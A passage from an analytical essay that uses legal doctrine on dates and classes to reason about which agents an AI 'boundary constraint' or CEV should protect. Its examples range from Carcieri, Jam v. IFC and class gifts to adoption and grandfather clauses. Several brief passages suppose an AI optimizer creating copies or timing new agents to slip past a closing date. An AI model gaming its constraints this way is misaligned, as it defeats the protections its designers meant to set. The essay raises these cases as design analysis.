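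This argument depends heavily on who is able to complain, but the list also includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't. One of Arbital's reasons for including them is that they will be present in the future. That reason applies equally to people born next year, whom the list leaves out.

Those left out also depend on the goodwill of those included. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people would want, even on reflection, to be allowed to own artificial sapient beings as slaves. It suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the system repeats the process without the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the system shuts down safely. A snapshot boundary constraint doesn't offer even this indirect protection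 to those left out, because nobody asks the agents on its list whether to protect anyone else.

A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that people now alive are the obvious group to count. Someone old-fashioned might want to count everyone who has ever lived, someone with many children might want to count future generations, and someone rich might prefer to weight people by their present influence. The commenter adds that weighting the living equally would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and so is unlikely to avoid conflict.

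The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objects that the set of people now alive is "hackable", because someone could try, before the system starts, to prolong the lives of only those people whose values they like. Hubinger also thinks it shouldn't matter morally who happens to have died recently or to be born soon, and worries that people alive now might impose very unjust policies on later generations.

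Hubinger therefore proposes two stages. The system would first extrapolate the wishes of present people, but only to decide what should count as a human. It would then extrapolate the wishes of everything in that class, which could include people who have died, haven't been born or never will be. Since the class doesn't depend on who is alive, nobody could change it just by causing births or deaths after the first stage. But the proposal needs weights, as Hanson's approach does. One person who replied to Hubinger warns that humans from very strange possible histories might outweigh those who actually exist.

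Hubinger accepts that ordinary CEV might arrive at the same class if living people wanted it to, but thinks fixing the procedure in advance would remove some bad incentives. According to another reply, fixing it in advance could create bad incentives, because a powerful group that disliked the procedure would have more reason to seize power before it began.

A third reply is to keep the set of living people but fix it at a specific timestamp. The reasons given are that war and murder can already change who is alive, and that the calculation might never settle if it had to account for every birth and death. How well this prevents hacking depends on the date. If the developers announce a future date, everyone has until then to influence who will be alive. If they choose a past date, killing people no longer removes them from the set, though it may destroy information the system needs to work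 out what they would have wanted. With either date, anyone born after it counts only as far as the people in the set would care about them.

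## Courts reading "now" and other time words in statutes

Drafters can avoid some of these disputes by writing a date into the rule, but they often write "now" instead. In the US Supreme Court's *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009), the justices had to decide what "now" meant in a law that was almost 75 years old. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 lets the Secretary of the Interior acquire land and hold it in trust for Native Americans. Trust land is exempt from state and local taxes, and trust status can free it from local regulations too. The Act defines "Indian" to include three groups:

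- members of "any recognized Indian tribe now under Federal jurisdiction"
- descendants of such members who were living on a reservation on 1 June 1934
- other people of "one-half or more Indian blood"

The first group is a snapshot if "now" means 1934, but new tribes can join it at any time if "now" means the day the Secretary takes the land.

### A tribe recognised in 1983

The Narragansett lived in what is now Rhode Island long before Europeans arrived. In 1880 the state persuaded them to give up their tribal authority and sell all but two acres of their remaining reservation for $5,000. They regretted it almost immediately. When they asked the federal government for help in the 1920s and 1930s, officials replied that the tribe was under the jurisdiction of the New England states. The federal government recognised the tribe in 1983.

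In 1991 the tribe's housing authority bought 31 acres to build homes, and a dispute began over whether the project had to comply with local regulations. The tribe asked the Secretary to take the land into trust, and the Secretary agreed in 1998. The state, its governor Donald Carcieri and the town of Charlestown challenged the decision and lost in the lower courts. The appeals court found that "now" could mean either when Congress passed the Act or when the Secretary used it, and deferred to the Secretary's reading.

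The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that "now" unambiguously means 1934. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, gave several reasons:

- Dictionaries of the period defined "now" as the present time or the time of speaking.
- Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress wrote "now or hereafter" when it wanted to include the future.
- If Congress had meant the time of application, it could have left out "now" altogether.
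- John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs who had apparently suggested the phrase, explained in 1936 that it covered tribes under federal jurisdiction "at the date of the Act".

The dictionaries are the weakest evidence here, because defining "now" as "the time of speaking" doesn't settle whether a statute's "now" means when it was enacted or when it is applied. The contrast with "now or hereafter" is much better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the second group in the definition has an exact date, 1 June 1934, and Congress could have given the first group one as well. The state thought Congress passed the Act to help the tribes that had lost land under earlier federal policy, while the Secretary thought Congress passed it to strengthen Indian communities in general. The majority declined to consider the Act's purpose because it found the wording clear.

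Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the case depended on the Act's definition of "tribe", not its definition of "Indian", which everyone else was arguing about. The Act lets the Secretary take land for an "Indian tribe or individual Indian", and it defines "tribe" separately, without the word "now". Stevens concluded that "now" limited only which individuals could qualify through membership. The majority replied that the definition of "tribe" refers to "any Indian tribe", so the limits on "Indian" apply to it too. Stevens called this circular, because the Act also defines "Indian" partly by reference to Indian tribes. That criticism is fair, but his own reading has an odd result. The Secretary could take land for a newly recognised tribe but not for an individual member, unless that member qualified in some other way.

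### Discovering who was on the list

Justice Stephen Breyer thought the word "now" could be read either way, but he joined the majority because of the record of the Senate hearing at which Collier suggested the phrase. He added that the 1934 date might exclude fewer tribes than it seemed to, because a tribe may have been under federal jurisdiction that year without the government knowing it.

After the Act passed, the Interior Department compiled a list of 258 tribes but wrongly left some out. The department didn't recognise the Stillaguamish until 1976, though they had held treaty rights against the United States since 1855. Officials in 1934 believed that the Grand Traverse Band had dissolved long before, but the department later concluded that it had existed continuously since 1675. A mistaken anthropological study had convinced the department that the Mole Lake Tribe no longer existed.

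Breyer read the phrase as requiring the tribe to have been under federal jurisdiction in 1934 but allowing the government to recognise it at any time. Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with this reading. They wanted to send the case back so that the Narragansett could try to prove federal jurisdiction in 1934, which nobody had attempted because the department had treated recognition and jurisdiction as the same thing. Breyer saw no realistic chance that the tribe would succeed.

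Breyer's point matters for any snapshot rule because a developer can store either a list of names or a date and a description, and the names may not match the description if somebody makes a mistake on launch day. An AI system that stores only the names will never protect an agent that the developer overlooked. One that stores the date and the description can correct the omission, but people can then dispute which agents are covered for as long as the rule lasts.

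Such disputes have followed *Carcieri*. The Department of the Interior's *The Meaning of “Under Federal Jurisdiction”* (2014) acknowledges that no definitive list existed in 1934, and sets out a test in two parts:

1. Had the United States, in or before 1934, acted in ways that show obligations to the tribe, responsibility for it or authority over it?
2. If the evidence comes from before 1934, was that status still intact in 1934?

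Evidence can include treaty negotiations, federal approval of the tribe's contracts, and the schooling of its children by the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Federal jurisdiction can exist without being exercised, so years of official neglect don't necessarily end it. A tribe that voted soon after 1934 on whether to accept the Act generally needs no other proof, whichever way it voted. Felix Cohen, one of the lawyers who drafted the original bill, quoted the words "now under Federal jurisdiction" and added "whatever that may mean". His office warned that the phrase was likely to "provoke interminable questions of interpretation".

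Some tribes have benefited from the test. *Carcieri v. Salazar* (Murphy, 2016), a report for Congress, describes an appeals court decision that upheld trust land for a tribe the government had not acknowledged until 2002.

The Department of the Interior has repeatedly changed what counts as proof of what happened in 1934. In *M-37055* (2020), its chief lawyer, the Solicitor, withdrew the 2014 test, citing uncertainty about which evidence tribes could use. The next administration restored the test in 2021 and wrote it into a regulation in December 2023. According to the law firm Schwabe's *Understanding Recent Changes to the Bureau of Indian Affairs Fee-to-Trust Regulations*, the regulation sorts evidence into conclusive, presumptive and probative kinds, and this should give tribes some relief from policy changes.

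In February 2025 the Department of the Interior suspended 20 legal opinions for review, including the one that had restored the test. Its index, *Solicitor's Opinions*, which has entries up to May 2026, still lists that opinion as under review. The suspension doesn't by itself repeal the regulation, but officials have also changed who applies it. Schwabe's *BIA Centralizes Decision Authority Over Off-Reservation and Initial Land Fee-to-Trust Applications* explains that for a year from 24 August 2026, the Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs decides all applications for land outside reservations and for a tribe's first trust land. A newly recognised tribe is likely to need such a decision.

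### Attempts to change the list

Congress could end the argument by amending the Act, and members began introducing bills to do so soon after the decision. One of them, H.R. 1208, would have let the department take land into trust for all 574 federally recognised tribes, according to Native News Online. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in June 2024, but it did not become law.

A narrower bill, H.R. 5257, followed in September 2025. It would confirm the status of land already in trust, provided that the federal government recognised the tribe when it took the land. The National Congress of American Indians' *Unpacking the "Carcieri Fix" and What H.R. 5257 Means for Tribal Sovereignty* (2025) calls this a "Carcieri Light Fix" because it would secure past decisions without changing the rules for future applications. The bill is therefore another snapshot, this time of land. A tribe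 that gained its land before the bill passed would be safe from this kind of lawsuit, while a tribe still waiting would have to prove its status in 1934. Congress Docket's *H.R. 5257* (2025) records no progress since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced.

Congress also extends the Act to individual tribes. The *Carcieri* majority cited several such laws as evidence that the 1934 definition didn't already cover everyone. A bill to apply the Act to the Lytton Rancheria of California passed the Senate in December 2025, and the National Indian Law Library's *U.S. Legislation* listed a new House bill for the same tribe in September 2026. This works for tribes that can find sponsors, but it makes protection depend on political influence.

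### Immunity that follows current law

Ten years after *Carcieri*, the Supreme Court held that a law without the word "now" did follow later changes. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives bodies such as the World Bank the "same immunity from suit" as "is enjoyed by foreign governments". In 1945 it was almost impossible to sue a foreign government in an American court. In 1952 the State Department stopped supporting immunity for governments' commercial activities, and Congress made the narrower rule law in 1976.

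The case was *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (IFC) (2019). The IFC finances private projects in poorer countries, and in 2008 it lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued it over pollution from the plant. The IFC claimed the near-total immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The plaintiffs argued that it had only the immunity that foreign governments have today, and they won by seven votes to one.

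The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies first on the word "same". Chief Justice John Roberts compared the Act with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave freed slaves the "same right" to make contracts and own property as white citizens. Courts read this as requiring continuing equality, not just the rights white citizens had in 1866. Roberts added that Congress could have granted "absolute immunity" or specified the law as it stood on a particular date, as it did in a 1992 law about land patents.

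Roberts also used a rule called the reference canon. When a statute refers to a general body of law, courts apply that law as it stands when a question arises, but when it cites a specific statute by title or section number, they apply the cited text as it stood when the new statute was passed. In 1890 an Illinois court read a company's right to "collect the same tolls" as other companies to mean the tolls allowed by current law. In 1896 an Illinois court read a tax law that cited a particular article of another statute as adopting that article without later amendments. The law of foreign governments' immunity is a general body of law, so the IFC's immunity changed with it.

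The IFC objected that development banks work by lending money, so an exception for commercial activity might leave them with little immunity. Roberts answered that the Act only sets a default level of immunity, which an organisation's charter can change. According to The ALI Adviser, Breyer, the only dissenter, thought the Court should have given more weight to the Act's purpose, history and consequences.

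Unlike *Carcieri*, which was about who holds a protection, *Jam* was about the protection's content. Both sides accepted that the 1945 Act covered the IFC, although governments founded it in the 1950s. The set of protected organisations was therefore open to later ones, and the parties disputed only how strong the protection was.

A boundary constraint needs a date for its content, as well as for its list and its test of agency. Suppose a rule forbids an AI system to enter anyone's home except where the law would allow the police to enter. If the rule follows current law and a legislature later expands police powers, the rule protects residents less. If the drafter instead cites the present law by section number, the old limit remains, but residents gain nothing from later improvements. Following current law can strengthen a protection or weaken it, and in *Jam* it weakened the IFC's immunity.

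### Wills and texts without a date

Someone may sign a will decades before it has any effect. Under England's Wills Act 1837, courts read what a will says about property as though the person had signed it immediately before death, unless the will shows a different intention. Lawyers summarise this by saying that a will speaks from death. A gift of "all my shares" therefore includes shares bought after signing, but the writer can override the default with a phrase such as "the shares I own on 1 March 2026". (Who counts as one of "my grandchildren" is a separate question, about when a class of beneficiaries closes.)

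The word "now" may not be enough to override it. In his *Carcieri* opinion, Breyer cites *Lusk's Estate*, a 1939 Pennsylvania case in which the court took property "now" owned to mean property owned when the will came into operation. In both cases, "now" referred to the date on which the document took effect. They seem to conflict because most statutes take effect soon after they are written, while a will may take effect many years later. If developers write a boundary constraint in 2026 for a system they launch in 2028, the same convention would make "the agents that exist now" mean the agents of 2028. The convention isn't universal, since Breyer also cites a 1990 case in which "now" meant the time when an official used a power.

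| Wording | Date that applies | Main cue |
|---|---|---|
| Tribe "now under Federal jurisdiction" | 1934, when the Act passed | "Now or hereafter" appears elsewhere in the Act |
| "Recognized" tribe, as Breyer reads it | Any date | No time word |
| "Same immunity" as foreign governments | When a question of immunity arises | A comparison with a general body of law |
| A numbered article of another statute | When the referring law passed | A specific citation |
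| Property "now" owned, in a will | When the will takes effect | A will has no effect before death |

When a text describes a group or a body of law in general terms without a date, these courts and judges mostly apply it to whatever fits the description when the text is used. Even Thomas assumes this when he argues that Congress could have left out "now", since leaving it out would have produced the tracking reading. Courts treat a citation to a specific law differently, reading that law as it stood when the citation was enacted, even without a time word. By these conventions, "do not cross the boundaries of agents" is a tracking rule, and a developer who wants a snapshot has to say so.

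However, the people who apply a rule may not follow the courts' conventions. Before *Carcieri*, the Interior Department had long held that the 1934 Act applied to every federally recognised tribe, and had taken land into trust on that basis. When the Supreme Court chose the other reading, some of that land became open to legal challenge. According to Murphy's report, later court decisions indicate that challengers must sue within six years of the department's decision, so older trust land is probably safe even if the tribe could not qualify today.

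## Gifts to a class of beneficiaries and when the class closes

A will can leave money "to my grandchildren" without naming them, and more grandchildren may be born long after the writer signs it. Lawyers call this a class gift. For more than two centuries, courts have had to decide when such a class closes to new members. They usually follow the tracking reading until a member can demand a share, and then fix the membership.

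The wording of a gift can change who receives it and how much they get, as an example in Waggoner's *Class Gifts under the Restatement (Third) of Property* (2007) shows. (The Restatement is an influential summary of American law, and Waggoner was its chief drafter.) A woman with three children signs a will leaving $100,000 "to my children". She then has two more, and one of the older three dies before her, leaving no children. The four survivors get $25,000 each. If she had written "to my three children" and named them, the two youngest would normally get nothing from the gift. The two surviving named children would get a third each, and the dead child's third would go to whoever inherits the rest of the woman's estate.

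A gift to people listed by name is therefore normally a snapshot, while a gift to a group can include people who join the group later. If a will describes the beneficiaries both ways, courts presume that the names control unless evidence shows that the will's writer wanted otherwise.

### When the class closes

A class is open while new members can still join and closed once they can't. Left alone, a class of grandchildren would stay open until the last of the writer's own children had died. Courts usually close it earlier, under what they call the rule of convenience. English lawyers also call it the rule in *Andrews v Partington*, after a case of 1791. HMRC's *CG37700*, a manual for British tax officials, gives the general principle that a class closes when any member first becomes entitled to take possession of a share. The date depends on the type of gift:

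- **"To my grandchildren":** the class closes when the writer dies. If there are no grandchildren yet, it stays open until no more can be born.
- **"To my husband for life, then to my grandchildren":** it closes when the husband dies, if there is a grandchild by then.
- **"To my grandchildren at 21":** it closes when the first of them reaches 21, or when the writer dies if one is already that old.

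A child in the womb on the closing date counts as a member if later born alive.

Suppose Ruth leaves $1.2 million in trust. Her husband gets the income for life, and the capital then goes to "my grandchildren". She has one grandchild, Ella, when she signs the will. Finn is born before Ruth dies, and Grace is born after Ruth's death but before her husband's. After he dies, the trustee pays out the capital, and Hugo is born two years later.

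| When the list closes | Ella | Finn | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Ruth signs the will | $1,200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When Ruth dies | $600,000 | $600,000 | 0 | 0 |
| When the first share falls due | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | 0 |
| Never | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Courts would normally close the class when Ruth's husband dies, so Hugo gets nothing. If the class never closed, Ella, Finn and Grace would each owe him $100,000. A fifth grandchild could then claim $60,000 from each of the four.

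Waggoner explains that each grandchild's share is one divided by the number of members, so the trustee can't calculate any share without knowing the largest number there could be. Paying early and correcting the shares later would be difficult, since Ella may have spent her money by the time Hugo is born. Bryant (1950) points out in *Future Interests* that members of an open class might have to put up costly bonds to compensate later arrivals, and that land is harder to sell if unborn people may have a claim to it.

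The rule can be hard on children born after the class closes. In the High Court of Australia's *Crane v. Crane* (1949), Arthur Crane had left most of his estate to his brother George's children, who would receive their shares at 21 or, for daughters, on marriage if that came sooner. George was a widower with three children when Arthur died in 1932, but he later remarried. His eldest son turned 21 in June 1939, which closed the class. William, a son of the second marriage, was born in July 1942 and got nothing.

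Justice Dixon explained that Arthur's will expressed two wishes that a trustee could not fully satisfy together. Arthur wanted all of George's children to share, but he also wanted each to receive a share at 21, when George might still have more children. Courts keep the class open for as long as they can without delaying the first payment. Dixon quoted a judge who described this in 1801 as an anxiety "to provide for as many children as possible with convenience".

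Closing the class sets a minimum share. A share can still grow if another member dies before qualifying, but no later birth can reduce it. (When George's daughter died at 19, a special clause in Arthur's will sent her share to his brothers instead.)

A will or trust deed can exclude the rule, and according to HMRC, many do. Bryant discusses a North Carolina will that left a house to three children "and any other children who may be borne to Robert and Peg Cole". The state's supreme court kept the class open until Robert or Peg died.

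A fund can also pay early members without closing the class. *Future Interests* (Ritchie 1940) describes a Minnesota will that left $2,000 to each grandnephew and grandniece at 25. The fund came to $21,000, less than the testator had expected. The court ordered that each be paid at 25 until the money ran out, which allowed ten full payments. This avoids working out a fraction for each member, but the money may run out before the youngest are paid.

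Income is easier to divide than capital because it arrives in instalments. Dixon quoted an earlier Australian judgment under which a trustee divides each instalment among those who are members or possible members when it arrives. A child born in March misses February's income but shares in April's, and nobody has to pay anything back.

An open class also gives families a reason to add members. Suppose Ella and Finn are the children of Ruth's son, and Grace is the only child of Ruth's daughter. The daughter's family gets a third of the money, or $400,000. If the daughter has another child before the class closes, her family gets half, or $600,000. Dividing the money by family line would remove this incentive. Waggoner gives a related reason for closing the class at a death, even though payment always comes later. If the class closed only on payment, people could manipulate who is included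 by speeding up or delaying the paperwork.

### How one possible latecomer could void a gift

Until modern reforms, including latecomers could void the gift for everyone under the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long people can tie up property after their deaths. Under the traditional rule, a future gift in a will is void unless it is certain, when the person who made the will dies, that the gift will either vest or fail within 21 years of the death of someone then alive. A gift vests when the recipient's right to it no longer depends on an uncertain event.

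A gift to a fixed list of people seldom breaks this rule, because everyone on the list is already alive. A gift to an open class is riskier, though in *Jee v. Audley* (1787) the risk was almost entirely imaginary. Edward Audley had left £1,000 to his niece Mary Hall and her descendants. If her line died out, the money would go to "the daughters then living" of John and Elizabeth Jee. The court understood that the Jees were about 70 and had four daughters.

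The judge, Lloyd Kenyon, refused to assume that people of that age could have no more children. The Jees might have a fifth daughter after Audley's death. Mary Hall's line might then die out more than 21 years after the death of everyone who had been alive when Audley died, so the fifth daughter could become entitled too late. Kenyon therefore held the whole gift void, and the four existing daughters lost their claim. He acknowledged that Audley might have meant only the daughters living at his death, and said that a gift to "daughters now living" would have been valid.

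The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson later found that both Jees had died in the 1770s, years before the judgment, without having another child. Mary Hall died childless in 1795. None of this would have changed the result, because the rule depended on what could have happened after Audley's death, not on what did. Kenyon's assumption about age seems less absurd now that fertility treatment exists. In the 1990s, a 63-year-old woman had a daughter with a donated egg.

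*Leake v. Robinson* (1817) involved no unlikely births. According to VanHofwegen, John Rowe's will created a trust for his grandson William and then for William's children. If William died childless, the money would go to his brothers and sisters when they reached 25. Casebriefs adds that William had one brother and four sisters when Rowe died, and that two more brothers were born before William died childless.

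The gift to William's siblings failed because of the age requirement of 25. A brother born after Rowe's death might still be a newborn when the last person alive at Rowe's death died, and he would then reach 25 four years after the deadline. The five siblings who were alive when Rowe died lost their shares too. Chief Justice Paxson of Pennsylvania stated the principle in 1889: if a class gift is "void as to any of the class, it is void as to all". The reason is again that no member's fraction is certain until the trustee knows whether the last possible member qualifies.

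English reforms have removed most of this danger. The Law of Property Act 1925 let courts read an age of 25 as 21 if the higher age would void the gift. But that didn't help gifts to distant generations. In *Haworth v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*, a dispute about taxes for the late 1960s, both sides accepted that a gift to a single class of the settlor's children and grandchildren would still be void.

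The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 1964 went further. Under it, courts presume that a woman over 55 will have no more children, and trustees can wait to see whether a member actually arrives too late. If necessary, courts can exclude only the late members and save the gift for the rest. An Act of 2009 replaced the old period with a fixed 125 years for most new trusts. Under these rules, William's existing siblings would almost certainly have kept their shares.

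Some American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities. Waggoner warns that in a perpetual trust, people may still be arguing about who counts as a descendant centuries after its creator died.

### Joining by adoption

A family can increase its share of a trust by having a child, which is slow and expensive, or by adopting an adult, which is much quicker. In a case decided in 1957, a mother had left property in trust for her son and then for his "heirs at law". The son had no children, so at 58 he adopted his 45-year-old wife, according to the law review note *Ability of Legatee-Husband to Adopt Wife*. Kentucky's highest court let her inherit as his heir.

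The same court rejected two similar claims in 1965, one by a man whose wife had adopted him when he was 74. It then abandoned its 1957 position with Osborne's opinion in *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity & Trust Company* (1967). Amelia Minary died in 1932, leaving a trust for her husband and three sons. When the last of them died, the capital was to go to her "then surviving heirs". Her son Alfred married Myra in 1934 and adopted her before he died in 1959.

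Kentucky's statute gave adopting an adult the same legal effect as adopting a child, so on a literal reading Myra was Amelia's heir. But the court called adopting an adult to bring them under an existing will an "act of subterfuge" that cheated the rightful heirs. It held that this shouldn't be allowed if the person who made the will clearly hadn't intended it. People could still adopt an adult to make that person their own heir.

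The opinion also cites a 1940 case in which a woman who could use some land only during her lifetime adopted a 32-year-old man. The court in that case reasoned that if he could inherit the land as her heir, she would practically own it, because she could choose who got it next.

The Restatement tries to solve the problem without having to establish anyone's motives. As Waggoner explains, someone who leaves money to another person's "children" gives that person some authority to decide who the children are, much like the authority of an agent. But the word implies a real relationship between parent and child. In a gift from somebody other than the adopter, an adopted person therefore counts only if one of these conditions holds:

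- The adoption took place before the person came of age.
- The adopter had acted as a parent before then.
- The adopter was the person's stepparent or foster parent.

An Iowa court had used a similar test in 1983. A woman of 58 had adopted her 44-year-old friend to make the friend the only beneficiary of her mother's trust. The court excluded the friend because there was no evidence that the two had ever been like parent and child.

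This is a better test than the one in *Minary*, since a couple can hide their reasons for an adoption but would struggle to fake years of raising a child. An equivalent may be harder to find for software agents, because an optimizer could make a thousand copies of an agent in a few seconds, each with the original's long history. A test based on an agent's past would accept them all unless it counted only experience since the copying.

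### Children conceived after a parent's death

The rules for closing a class were based on the assumption that death ends a person's ability to have children. Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos have made that assumption false. Robert Capato stored sperm before chemotherapy for cancer and died in March 2002. His widow, Karen, conceived the following January and gave birth to twins 18 months after his death. She applied for Social Security survivors benefits for the twins.

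In *Astrue v. Capato* (2012), the US Supreme Court unanimously accepted the government's view that the twins' eligibility depended on whether they could inherit from Robert under state law if he left no will. The lower court had found that he lived in Florida, where a child had to be conceived before the parent's death to inherit without a will. Robert's will mentioned only his three existing children, although the couple had told their lawyer that they wanted any future children to be treated equally. Twins in the same position could qualify in a state with a different inheritance law.

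Although the benefits were not a class gift, a will that leaves money to a man's "children" raises the same problem. The Restatement includes a child conceived after the father's death if he consented to be a parent and the child is born within a reasonable time. Waggoner says that deciding what is reasonable means weighing the prompt settlement of estates against the survivor's need for time to grieve.

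The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt, replaces this judgment with fixed limits. When a class closes at the parent's death, Colorado's version, *C.R.S. Section 15-11-705*, treats a child as living on that date if the child was in the womb within 36 months of the death or born within 45 months. The child must also survive for 120 hours after birth. The Capato twins would have easily met these limits, which also appear in New Mexico's *Uniform Probate Code § 45-2-705* and Maine's *Probate Code § 2-705*.

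California's statute, also on FindLaw, is stricter and requires the child to be in the womb within two years of the death certificate or a court's finding of death. Someone must also give notice within four months that the genetic material is available, so that whoever is distributing the property knows another child may be born.

The 36-month and 45-month limits don't apply if the class closes later than the parent's death. Suppose Ruth's son dies and leaves frozen sperm, with his consent to its use, and Ruth's husband lives for another 20 years. Under the Restatement, a grandchild conceived 19 years after the son's death could still share in the $1.2 million, because the class stays open until Ruth's husband dies. The problem is worse with stored software, because anyone with the file can start a new copy at any time. A class of software agents would therefore never close unless a rule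 closed it.

### Tracking first and freezing later

A boundary constraint could follow the same pattern by tracking the population until a closing time, T, and then keeping the list as it stands:

- Before T: P_t = A_t.
- From T onward: P_t = A_T.

In the example with agents A, B and C, suppose that T is time 3, just after the merger. The list is then A1, A2, D and M. D is protected, which it would not have been under a snapshot at time 0, and nobody needs to decide which copy is the real A. But the same questions arise again if any of the four splits or merges after T, and anyone who arrives after T has no protection.

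The closing date also creates an incentive to delay creating agents. In the earlier server example, the optimizer would do best to start D just after T, because it could then get D's work without having to respect D's boundary. People who want protection for their software have the opposite incentive and might start thousands of copies just before T.

In a family trust, the class usually closes when someone dies or turns 21. Few people can change that date, and the trustee gains nothing from it. A developer who copied this rule would need a date that the optimizer could neither influence nor exploit. Keeping the date secret might help, though a capable system might guess it.

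The main reason for closing a class doesn't apply well to boundaries. Hugo can get a share of Ruth's money only if his cousins get less, but protecting him from assault takes nothing from them. A prohibition is more like a trust's income, because the actor can start respecting each new agent when it arrives without undoing anything it did earlier.

The exception is a scarce resource that someone has already divided up. If the three original agents had divided all 100 units of the server's memory among themselves, D could get 10 units only by taking them from the others. A developer could then close the list for memory but keep it open for protection against intrusion. D might have to wait for memory to become free, but nobody would be allowed to break into whatever space it eventually received.

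## Grandfather clauses and vested rights

Legislatures also divide people by date, usually when they tighten a rule. They often apply the stricter rule only to newcomers and exempt those already in place through a grandfather clause. Many building codes, for example, require fire sprinklers in new buildings but not in old ones unless the owner renovates.

A vested right is stronger than a grandfather clause. A legislature can usually repeal its own grandfather clause, but it cannot remove a vested right, or cannot do so without compensation. In American land-use law, a builder who has a valid permit and has already done substantial work can usually finish under the old rules even if the zoning changes.

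Grandfather clauses and vested rights resemble the snapshot reading because they favour those in place on a particular date. They provide evidence about how lawmakers choose such dates and how people behave before and after them.

### Two dates in Oklahoma

The term "grandfather clause" comes from American voting laws. In 1910 Oklahoma amended its constitution to require voters to pass a literacy test. The amendment exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866 or earlier, anyone who had then lived in a foreign nation, and their lineal descendants. It didn't mention race, but according to *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, only 57 of the 55,684 Black people in Oklahoma in 1900 met the 1866 standard.

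The clause exempted few Black men because very few could vote in January 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying the vote because of race. A date in 1871 would have exempted many more Black Oklahomans, because they or their fathers could vote by then. BlackPast's *Guinn v. United States* points out that the foreign-residence category exempted European immigrants and their descendants. A man enslaved in Texas until 1865 had to take the test, but an immigrant who had been living in Bavaria in 1866 did not, and neither did his grandchildren.

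Federal attorneys prosecuted two election officials, Frank Guinn and J. J. Beal, for enforcing the clause. In 1915 the Supreme Court unanimously held the clause unconstitutional. Chief Justice Edward White found no reason to base the right to vote on a time before the Fifteenth Amendment, except to restore the conditions the Amendment had ended. The State Historical Society of Iowa's *Guinn v. United States* notes that the Court struck down the literacy test too.

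Anyone drafting a snapshot rule should be able to answer White's question of why the rule uses one date and not another. Choosing the day an AI system launches has an ordinary explanation, because that is when the rule starts to bind the system. A developer who protected "all agents that existed in 2015" would exclude nearly all of today's software agents without mentioning software, and would have to explain the choice of 2015.

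Oklahoma's replacement law used a more recent date. People who had voted in 1914 kept the vote. Everyone else who was qualified in 1916 had to register between 30 April and 11 May of that year or lose the vote for life. But the grandfather clause was still in force in 1914, so that year's voters were largely people it had allowed to vote. The invalid clause continued to affect who could vote until the Supreme Court rejected the replacement in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939).

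A list of agents can preserve an old exclusion in the same way. Suppose a company has long refused to register a certain kind of software agent. If it adopts a boundary constraint that protects "every agent on our register today", the constraint will still exclude agents of that kind even after the company starts registering them.

### Why lawmakers spare those already in place

Most grandfather clauses have more respectable motives. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) surveys them. Many people think it unfair to change the rules after someone has relied on them to make an investment. Building pollution controls into a new factory is also often cheaper than adding them to an old one.

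Regulators also exempt existing equipment for political reasons. Its owners know they will have to pay and can organise, while the owners of future equipment may not yet know who they are. California's car owners successfully fought a 1960s proposal to make them fit pollution controls to cars already on the road, and regulators concentrated on new cars instead. Arbital's case for starting coherent extrapolated volition from people now alive is political in the same way.

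The legal scholar Louis Kaplow disputed the fairness argument in 1986. He argued that a change in the law is much like the other business risks investors already bear, such as changes in prices or technology. If the government shields investors from changes in the law, they have too little reason to avoid projects that a future law may rightly restrict.

An exemption can also protect established firms from competition. As Stavins explains, a strict pollution standard may reduce an industry's output and raise its prices. New firms would normally enter and compete away the extra profits, but tougher standards for new plants make this harder. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, calls grandfathering "an invitation to rent-seeking", which means trying to profit from government favours instead of producing something of value. The Cato Institute adds that the exemption has no basis in public health,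 because pollution from an old plant is as harmful as pollution from a new one.

Reliance seems to me a good reason not to worsen the position of existing parties suddenly, but it is no reason to deny newcomers a protection that leaves existing parties no worse off. If a developer promises people in 2026 that an AI system will respect their boundaries, they can reasonably object to the developer later withdrawing the promise. They would have much less reason to object if the developer extended the promise to children born in 2030.

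### Old power plants that kept running

The best evidence on how exemptions affect behaviour comes from the US Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments, which set federal limits on pollution from new industrial plants but exempted most existing ones. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) blames this exemption for grave and lasting harm to public health. The 1977 amendments introduced New Source Review, a programme that effectively required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers. These remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases and cost at least $25 million for a 100-megawatt boiler.

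Lawmakers expected the exemption to matter less as old plants retired, which they thought would take about 30 years. But Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) report in *Still your grandfather's boiler* that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

Stavins uses a simple model to explain why owners might keep old equipment longer. Let N be a machine's yearly revenue after all costs except maintenance, C(t) its maintenance cost at age t, r the interest rate and M the price of a new machine. In a competitive industry, a new machine only just pays for itself over its working life, T:

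∫₀ᵀ [N − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt = M

An owner retires a machine when a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine brings in that year. A rule that requires scrubbers on new machines makes them more expensive, so firms build fewer. The resulting scarcity raises what a machine brings in until new ones break even again. Old machines also earn more, without needing a scrubber, so it pays to run them longer. If maintenance costs $1 million in the first year and rises by $1 million a year, an increase in a machine's yearly income from $30 million to $36 million extends its life from 30 years to 36.

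In the newest study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) find that exemption from New Source Review reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and increased its running time by about 1,150 hours a year. They estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage annually.

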